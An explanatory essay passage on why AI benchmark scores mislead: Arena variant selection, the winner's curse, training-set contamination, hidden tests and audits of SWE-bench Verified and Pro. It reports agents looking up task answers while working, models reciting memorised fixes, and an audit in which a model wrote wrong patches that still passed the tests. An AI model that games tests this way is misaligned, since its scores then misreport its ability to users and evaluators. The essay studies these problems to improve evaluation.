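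They read this as overfitting to the leaderboard. The experiment shows that Arena data raises scores on Arena-style prompts without raising exam scores. But a multiple-choice exam cannot detect whether a model has become better at open-ended conversation, so some of the improvement may be useful to people who ask similar questions. A test with fresh prompts from a different group of users would have distinguished better between overfitting and real improvement.

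Singh and colleagues also criticise how Arena retires models. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but they found that Arena had, without any announcement, almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors. This affected 89% of open-source models and 87.8% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing models can distort the ratings if visitors' requests change. English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly half between April 2023 and January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a rating based largely on English. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of all four. However, the simulation assumed very large shifts, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and only 20% on the second. It shows that the distortion is possible, but not how large it is on the real leaderboard.

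### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena rejected most of the criticism. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which left out open-weight models, and put the share at 40.9%. The two sides hardly differ on that point, since the paper's own estimates for open-weight and other open models add up to 38.6%. Arena objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the result does not directly measure votes on the live site.

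The operators ran their own simulation with identical models and found that the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since by a rough calculation 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles give a standard error of about 6 points, and the formula above then puts the best of 50 about 14 points too high. The operators add in their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the paper's simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

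That defence is right about luck but leaves out the effect of style. If voters reward emoji and a cheerful tone, a developer that tests 27 variants will find the one with the most appealing style. More votes won't remove that variant's lead, because voters really do prefer it. Its Arena rating will be accurate, but a buyer who wants correct code will learn little from the lead.

Arena also argued that selection bias soon disappears because new votes keep arriving, but how soon depends on the number of new votes. If a variant is selected on 3,000 votes that inflate its rating by 11 points, pooling them with 2,000 new votes lowers the expected inflation to three-fifths of 11, or about 6.6 points. Using only the new votes would remove the inflation immediately but make the rating less precise.

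The rules have since changed. In May 2025 LMArena, now called Arena, promised to label models "provisional" if their makers had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a "preliminary" label in September 2025. This label applies to any model that its maker tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many variants there were, and stays until the model has received "enough" new votes.

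The site has also tightened the rule that mattered in the Llama 4 case. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a rating listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and public models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it has retested the model.

The policy still allows developers to test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want. It sets no fixed limit on how many they can test and doesn't require anyone to publish the discarded scores. Arena also has a commercial interest here, since it supports itself partly by selling evaluations to the laboratories that make the models, according to its *FAQ*.

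### The winner's curse on an honest leaderboard

Even if every developer submitted only one model and published its score, the top-ranked model would still tend to be overrated because of the regressional Goodhart effect. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and overpays.

The top places in a ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would change the order most. On data from popular voting sites, including Chatbot Arena, they found that removing as little as 0.003% of votes, or three in 100,000, could change the top places. They chose the votes deliberately, so this is a worst case and not the probability that the leader is ranked wrongly.

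Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much luck has inflated the scores on a leaderboard. They start with a table of every model's result on every one of N tasks. A computer draws a smaller number of tasks, m, at random from the table, allowing repeats, and ranks the models on that sample. It takes the winner and subtracts its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. The difference is the winner's luck in that draw. After thousands of draws, the correction is

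√(m/N) × the average luck of the winner

and the researchers subtract it from the top score. They do the same for second place, third place and so on.

Each sample has to contain fewer tasks (m) than the benchmark (N) because some equally good models already have different scores by chance. Resampling all N tasks would treat too much of that difference as real. Smaller samples are noisier, so closely matched models swap places more often, roughly as they would on a new set of tasks. Multiplying by √(m/N) then reduces the result to the noise level of the full benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 coding tasks, each sample contains 268.

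In a snapshot from February 2026, two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute 0.9 points of that score to luck, and their correction lowers both systems to 78.3%. Each came first in roughly 30% of the draws, and the third-placed system did so in 26%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

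They applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The top score fell by more than one percentage point on seven benchmarks. On 12, the leading group contained more than one model, meaning that these models' plausible ranks (the range covering at least 80% of the draws) overlapped. The table shows eight of the 14.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
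| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 of 208 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 of 14 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

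The largest corrections are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but the number of tasks isn't the only factor. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same number, yet Telecom has a clear winner and needs almost no correction.

Among closely matched models, the inflation is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.45 would take about 2,000 tasks, and reaching 0.1 would take about 40,000, assuming similar tasks and the same field of models. Few benchmark builders could write that many good coding tasks, so reporting a shared lead is usually more practical.

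Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each benchmark at random into two halves, picking the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks before correction and 0.73 afterwards. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score, the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

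The method can also correct too much. In a simulated contest between two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, luck inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted almost 0.2. The size of a leading group also depends on how cautious the analyst is. On SWE-bench Verified, it grows from 13 models to 24 if the ranges must cover 95% of the draws.

The correction only covers luck in the choice of tasks, and it requires the results of all the models that were compared. If a developer tested 27 versions and withdrew 26, the leaderboard contains only one of those results, and the method cannot adjust for the other 26.

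### What the remedies would cost

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Readers could then see how many versions had competed and discount the winning score accordingly, though the score itself would be no lower. But developers' failed experiments and unreleased products would also become public, and some developers would probably stop submitting early versions. Visitors would then lose their preview of new models, and developers would lose feedback that can help them choose a better version.

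In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison proposes something milder, a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker tested and their scores. Even the number alone would be useful, because readers who know the standard error could use it to estimate roughly how inflated the published score is, and it would reveal much less about a company's plans.

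Limiting private entries would reduce score inflation. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, allowing each provider at most three variants at a time. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of three equally good versions scores about 8.5 points too high on average, compared with 20 for the best of 27. The limit would have to cover a whole launch, as they also recommend, because testing nine rounds of three variants inflates the best score as much as testing 27 at once. It would also rule out some legitimate testing, since developers often finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and users' votes are a reasonable way to choose between them.

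Arena could instead let developers test as many variants as they liked, then rate the chosen one using only new votes. This would keep lucky results during testing from inflating the rating, without revealing which variants did poorly. However, each release would need a few thousand extra votes, and the rating would arrive after the launch, when many buyers and journalists had already formed a view. Developers would also keep the extra prompts and whatever they had learned about voters' tastes.

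These rules all depend on an operator who can count the entries. A developer that can download a benchmark and run it privately can test 50 versions of a model, or one version with 50 different prompts, and announce the best result. Nobody outside the company will know about the other 49 unless it chooses to report them.

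## Training on the test, and whether hidden or new questions prevent it

A developer that can download a benchmark can also train on it, on purpose or by accident. The bakery question, for example, has 4 trays of 12 rolls and 30 rolls sold. If the training data includes a web page with that question and the answer 18, the model may learn only that answer. Another page might have the same problem in different words, with a florist who fills 4 buckets with 12 tulips each and sells 30. Or the developer might train the model on thousands of other word problems because customers want help with arithmetic, which few people would call cheating. Any of these can raise the score, but their effects on the model's underlying ability are very different.

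Training on test questions, whether copied or reworded, counts as contamination. Training on other word problems doesn't, because no test question has leaked, but it can distort a comparison between models just as much.

### Copied questions

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch to measure the effect of including exact copies of a test in the training text. They used the test portion of MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and varied the number of copies from zero to 3,162 across models.

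Models that had seen ten or fewer copies of the problems did about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Each change sent scores back to practically zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models, which showed that the contaminated models could recite solutions but had learned no usable mathematics.

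The recitation was also fragile. Language models pick each word with an adjustable amount of randomness, called temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong word can make a model stop following a memorised solution, and this is more likely in long solutions.

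The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. By a rough calculation, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, a far larger share than a benchmark leaked onto a few websites would make up of a modern training set. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Models this small could hardly have learned competition mathematics from any data, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger model would learn from the same text.

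### Reworded questions

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, even if the two look very different.

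They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the model on copies of one half, and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were MuSR (reasoning problems set in stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short programming tasks). For each, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and where they tried several kinds of rewording, it shows results for the simplest.

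| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: copied half / other half | Reworded copies: copied half / other half | Related benchmark: before / after reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3 / 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions it had never seen in any form, but it did no better on a related set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR questions had almost no effect.

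The results on the other two benchmarks are less consistent. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, by almost 12 points, so the model seems to have become better at programming. The MuSR result is also weaker evidence because the model scored close to the guessing rate of 24% on the detective puzzles, which may have been too hard to show an improvement. The training examples also included step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. A better teacher model produced larger gains, so part of the improvement probably came from the quality of the reasoning.

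Test problems can end up in training data by accident. Researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's early training text and all of its later training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Their definition of a duplicate is broad, though. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is ordinary code that does this. A human programmer would also learn something useful from that code, so it is debatable whether every such match should count as contamination.

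They also tested a more realistic rate of contamination. About 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated any given MBPP problem, so they mixed reworded MuSR questions into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR left out of training than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo, about 6 of those points arose because the clean model got worse in the later passes. The rate also came from MBPP rather than MuSR, and the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's real training data.

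### Practice on the same kind of question

A model can gain a large advantage without seeing any test question, copied or reworded. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K, the two most influential benchmarks of the time. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers around then began to report such practices as adding question-and-answer material to early training. They then fitted the formula

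accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the guessing rate. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next they trained every model on the same data before each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems before GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, including some that had scored no better than guessing, while the newer ones gained little. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

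A controlled version of the experiment supports this explanation. Giving practice to only some of the older models reproduced the kind of lead that newer models had shown, and giving every model further practice removed it.

The format of the questions mattered too. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally check which answer text a model gives the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no lead there until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared. These models were better at multiple-choice exams but didn't necessarily know more. Memorising MMLU itself would not explain why their advantage appeared on ARC and HellaSwag as soon as the format changed.

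Giving every model the same practice changed many comparisons based on these benchmarks. The Qwen 1.5 family had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but afterwards all three followed nearly the same trend line. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 21 places. The apparent gain in performance per unit of computing power since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

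Some of that progress was still useful. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar computing power to train but costs far more to run. Practising for a test can also build the ability being tested. Skill with multiple-choice options is of little use to someone who never sets such exams, but a model that improves by working through 600,000 maths problems has presumably become better at solving maths problems.

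Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics, held 2,340 metres above sea level in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the organisers let everyone do it. Doing the same for language models is demanding, because the evaluator has to train every model and needs enough suitable material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reduces the need for material by starting from a single question drawn at random from the benchmark.

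### Looking for leaked questions

Most developers look for contamination by matching text. They remove a training document if it shares, say, 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on the semantic duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

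Filters meant to remove test questions can miss even exact copies. Olmo 3's developers filtered its training data, but the data still contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, word for word, and they reported the model's scores on that test. They have since corrected the error. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some filters that developers use to select high-quality text increase the share of leaked test questions, perhaps because exam questions look like good educational writing.

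A small training dataset can be checked more thoroughly for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, about 5 million possible pairs, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Nobody can compare meanings this exhaustively across trillions of words of web text.

Outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on test questions, because they don't have the training data. *Position*, a paper calling on developers to disclose overlap between training and test data, examined 30 models and found that developers had done so for only nine. Four of those nine had openly licensed training data that anyone could search.

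In July 2026, people inspecting the open training data of Soofi S, a language model released by a German consortium, found reworded questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, in English and German. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium had meant to include only practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but the website that hosts it labels the whole test "train", and the consortium's software relied on that label.

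Watching the scores during training had not revealed the mistake, because the model's GPQA score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% without a sudden jump, and its scores on other tests rose by similar amounts. The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, but their ranking did not change. A developer that kept its data secret could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

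Benchmark builders can also put a marker, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file of the test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string, it was probably trained on one of the files, or at least on a page that quoted the marker. But people can copy or reword questions without including the marker, so a model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the test.

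### New questions of equal difficulty

Writing a new version of a test makes it possible to check whether a model was trained on the original without seeing the training data. Researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, following the example of the ImageNet re-test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes their 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k.

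People wrote all the problems without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. The researchers discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer, then selected a set whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems each, and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets. If anything, GSM1k is slightly easier, so harder questions are unlikely to explain a lower score on it.

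Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse in almost every size and version, and scores also fell substantially for several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed almost no drop. Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

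Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier models' good results. The developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough that having seen the old questions hardly matters. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for just one model.

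They then used a recall probe to test whether memorisation explained the gaps. The probe measures how probable a model finds the exact text of a test question:

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each piece of text xᵢ given what came before, and c is the number of characters. A model that has been trained on a question many times should assign its text a higher probability. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

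Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned fairly low probability to the GSM8K text. Its makers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models assigned the text high probability but had almost no gap, even though their makers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. A recall probe can therefore miss a model that has benefited indirectly and flag one that has not benefited.

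New questions, such as those in GSM1k, would expose a model that had memorised particular questions, but not one with shallow generalisation, which does well on every question of the same type. The 20-point gain on MuSR would also have appeared on new MuSR-style questions. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one, as long as the model scores well above guessing on it. If only the main score rises, the gain is probably shallow.

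### Hidden and renewed tests

Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so benchmark builders often keep their test sets hidden. Scale AI did not publish GSM1k at first, but promised to release the problems in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Delaying release protects the test while it is useful and lets outsiders inspect it later.

But the researchers could test commercial models only by sending the questions to the companies that ran them. They believed these companies do not normally train on such queries, and they held back a few finished problems in case the others leaked.

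Each score from a hidden test also reveals some information about the answers, as the majority-vote attack on Kaggle's leaderboard showed. The organiser therefore has to limit the feedback as well as hide the questions.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions makes old leaks useless. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a continuously refreshed benchmark, or one that draws its questions at random from a growing pool. A program can also generate new questions by putting different numbers into a template. This takes little effort, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

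Replacing a benchmark's questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model gets 80% in March and its successor gets 84% on new questions in June, the June questions may just have been easier. The organiser has to match the difficulty of the old questions, with checks like those for GSM1k, or run the older models again on each new set. Hiding or replacing the questions also doesn't stop a developer from practising on similar ones.

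NIST, which supplied the data for DARPA's early speech tests, now runs its own hidden tests. NIST (2026) set out the plan for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models for testing. Participation is voluntary. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, on data the developers have not seen, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Data owners learn how leading models perform on their own material, which a general benchmark cannot measure.

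AITE began with three tests, involving quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST plans to add a few tests and models at first and eventually to run hundreds, but it has set no dates for the later phases. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. So far AITE is more useful as a working example of blind testing than as a guide to choosing a model.

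### Whether hidden tests stay useful for longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study for the ICML machine-learning conference, found no meaningful difference in saturation between hidden and public benchmarks, although many benchmark builders expect hidden tests to remain informative for longer. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models and their scores are near its ceiling. The study measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks, using an index based on how tightly the top five scores cluster, and rated 29 of them highly saturated.

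However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test sets. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so even if hiding the test set made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance that none of those four was saturated. That result would therefore not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study does not support the belief that hiding test sets delays saturation, but it could easily have missed a large effect.

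A test can saturate even if its questions stay secret. Hiding them is meant to prevent models from scoring higher because they have already seen the questions. If models really learn to solve grade-school word problems, they will approach 100% even on a perfectly guarded test, and its builders can retire it without concluding that secrecy failed. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can be a sign of mastery, and consider it harmful only when the test no longer detects differences that still exist.

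Some tests lose the power to separate closely matched models because they have too few questions. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, which is consistent with this. Older benchmarks were also somewhat more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of work on a fixed target are responsible, but genuine progress over the same years would produce the same pattern, and their data cannot distinguish between the two. Faulty scoring can also stall a benchmark, as OpenAI reported of SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger, rotating hidden portions, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

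### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. Scale AI's writers produced 2,108 problems for GSM1k, and about a third failed a check in which a second person tried to solve them. Scale AI caught those itself, but users of a hidden benchmark have to trust that its builders were equally careful.

Public tests let outsiders find errors that the builders missed. While working on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that a widely used open-source harness marked about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions wrong. They could see this because the solutions and the software were both public, and they helped the developers fix the error. Outsiders also need to read the questions to judge construct validity, since they can learn little about what a test demands from a title such as "mathematical reasoning".

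Keeping test questions private also gives an advantage to whoever holds them. An organisation that builds models and keeps a private test can study the questions, tune its models to them and decide which results to announce. A funder may gain some of this advantage if its contract includes access to the questions. Rivals can't detect any of this from the published scores.

After the GPQA leak, Soofi's consortium pointed to a separate evaluation on withheld questions, which had confirmed its model's results. Ellamind, the company that held those questions and ran the evaluation, was a member of the consortium. The questions may well have been sound and the model may never have seen them, but a sceptical buyer had no way to check. NIST has no competing model to promote, so a test it controls avoids this conflict of interest, though outsiders still can't examine the questions.

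## Coding-agent tests with broken tasks and retrievable answers

SWE-bench is the best-known family of benchmarks for coding agents. Many of its tasks are public, so outsiders can check them for mistakes. Several groups have found that some tasks have tests that reject correct code or accept wrong code, and that some agents looked up the answers while they worked. Faulty tests can understate or overstate a model's ability, whereas looked-up answers can only overstate it.

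### How a repaired bug becomes a task

Programmers who share code on the website GitHub report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits changed code as a pull request, often with unit tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new unit tests on the code before and after the fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

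The model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix, but not the unit tests. It has to produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The harness applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that already passed before the fix, to check whether the patch broke anything. The model solves the task only if all these tests pass.

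The tasks are realistic, with projects averaging 438,000 lines of code, and a computer can mark them without a human or AI judge. In 2023, the best-performing model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

The weakness of the design is that programmers wrote the unit tests to check one particular fix, which they already knew. They had no reason to make the tests accept a different solution written by somebody who had read only the issue.

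### Choosing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library ignored an option called "copy". The developers decided to retire the option, and their unit test required a warning with the exact wording they had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent therefore had almost no chance of passing.

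To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the unit tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or more excluded the task.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the review excluded 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these for SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

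The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of quick tasks, which explains some of the increase. But agents also scored higher on tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the excluded tasks had probably made the original benchmark underestimate their ability.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

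One flawed task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. The task is to make the diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code stating what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the original fix wrote a function called get_annotation. The unit tests load that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention the name. An agent that put the same logic in a function called read_hint would produce correct diagrams but fail the task, because the tests would stop with an error when they couldn't find get_annotation.

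In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the unit tests enforced details of this kind. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the task description. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three although the task description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had chosen because a model struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. The 362 unaudited tasks probably include fewer tests that reject correct code, since o3 passed them consistently. But they could include many tests that accept wrong code, which the audit could not have found.

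If no legitimate solution could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the record at the time. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the unit tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which release of the Django web framework had introduced it.

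OpenAI then tested whether models had memorised the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and unit tests, and had it prompt another model over 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit details. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also made sure that GPT-5's prompts had not disclosed too much about the task.

Models from three developers reproduced fixes from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix, including the exact condition added to the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when prompted with only the task's identifier.

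These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. They do not show how many points the models gained from this, because OpenAI did not publish how often the models recalled fixes, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may not use it when solving the task. OpenAI concluded that better scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. Its evidence supports this best for small gains near the ceiling, and does not show that memorisation caused the much larger rise since 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

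### Unit tests that accept wrong code

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for tests in SWE-bench Verified that accept wrong patches. They added unit tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not exercise. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

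A stronger test can also be unfair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such audits, Yu and colleagues found that the tests they had added were tied to details of the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. They classified only 100 of the 2,184 rejected patches by hand, so the corrected scores depend heavily on the remaining tests being fair.

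Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had an AI model try to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 134 sets of published results, models scored about 14 points higher on those 14 tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The sample is small, and all 14 tasks come from two projects, so the rate for the whole benchmark is uncertain. Weakly tested tasks may also be easier in ways that the difficulty ratings missed.

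Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches can cancel out in the total score. Suppose a model writes correct patches for 75 of 100 tasks. If strict tests reject 12 of those and weak tests accept 12 of its 25 wrong patches, it still scores 75%, even though 24 tasks are marked incorrectly. An equally able model that solves a different 75 tasks might have only five correct patches rejected and, with 12 wrong ones still accepted, score 82%.

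### SWE-bench Pro and its audit

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks and kept 858 hidden. The other 276 came from private code it had bought from start-ups. On average, the original fix changed 107 lines of code, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

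The new design addressed both problems that OpenAI later reported in SWE-bench Verified. The public tasks came from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse the code. Deng and colleagues hoped these licences would discourage companies from training on it. Each task also came with a list of human-written requirements and the names of any functions that the unit tests would call, which would have fixed the pylint task.

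At launch, Scale AI reported best scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, although most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. On the private start-up code, GPT-5 scored only 14.9%. Eight months later, the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. Better models explain only part of this rise, because the starting point depended heavily on how Scale AI ran the model. Deng and colleagues also report a score of 41.8% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

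In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each of these by running its tests and reading the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, without naming a replacement.

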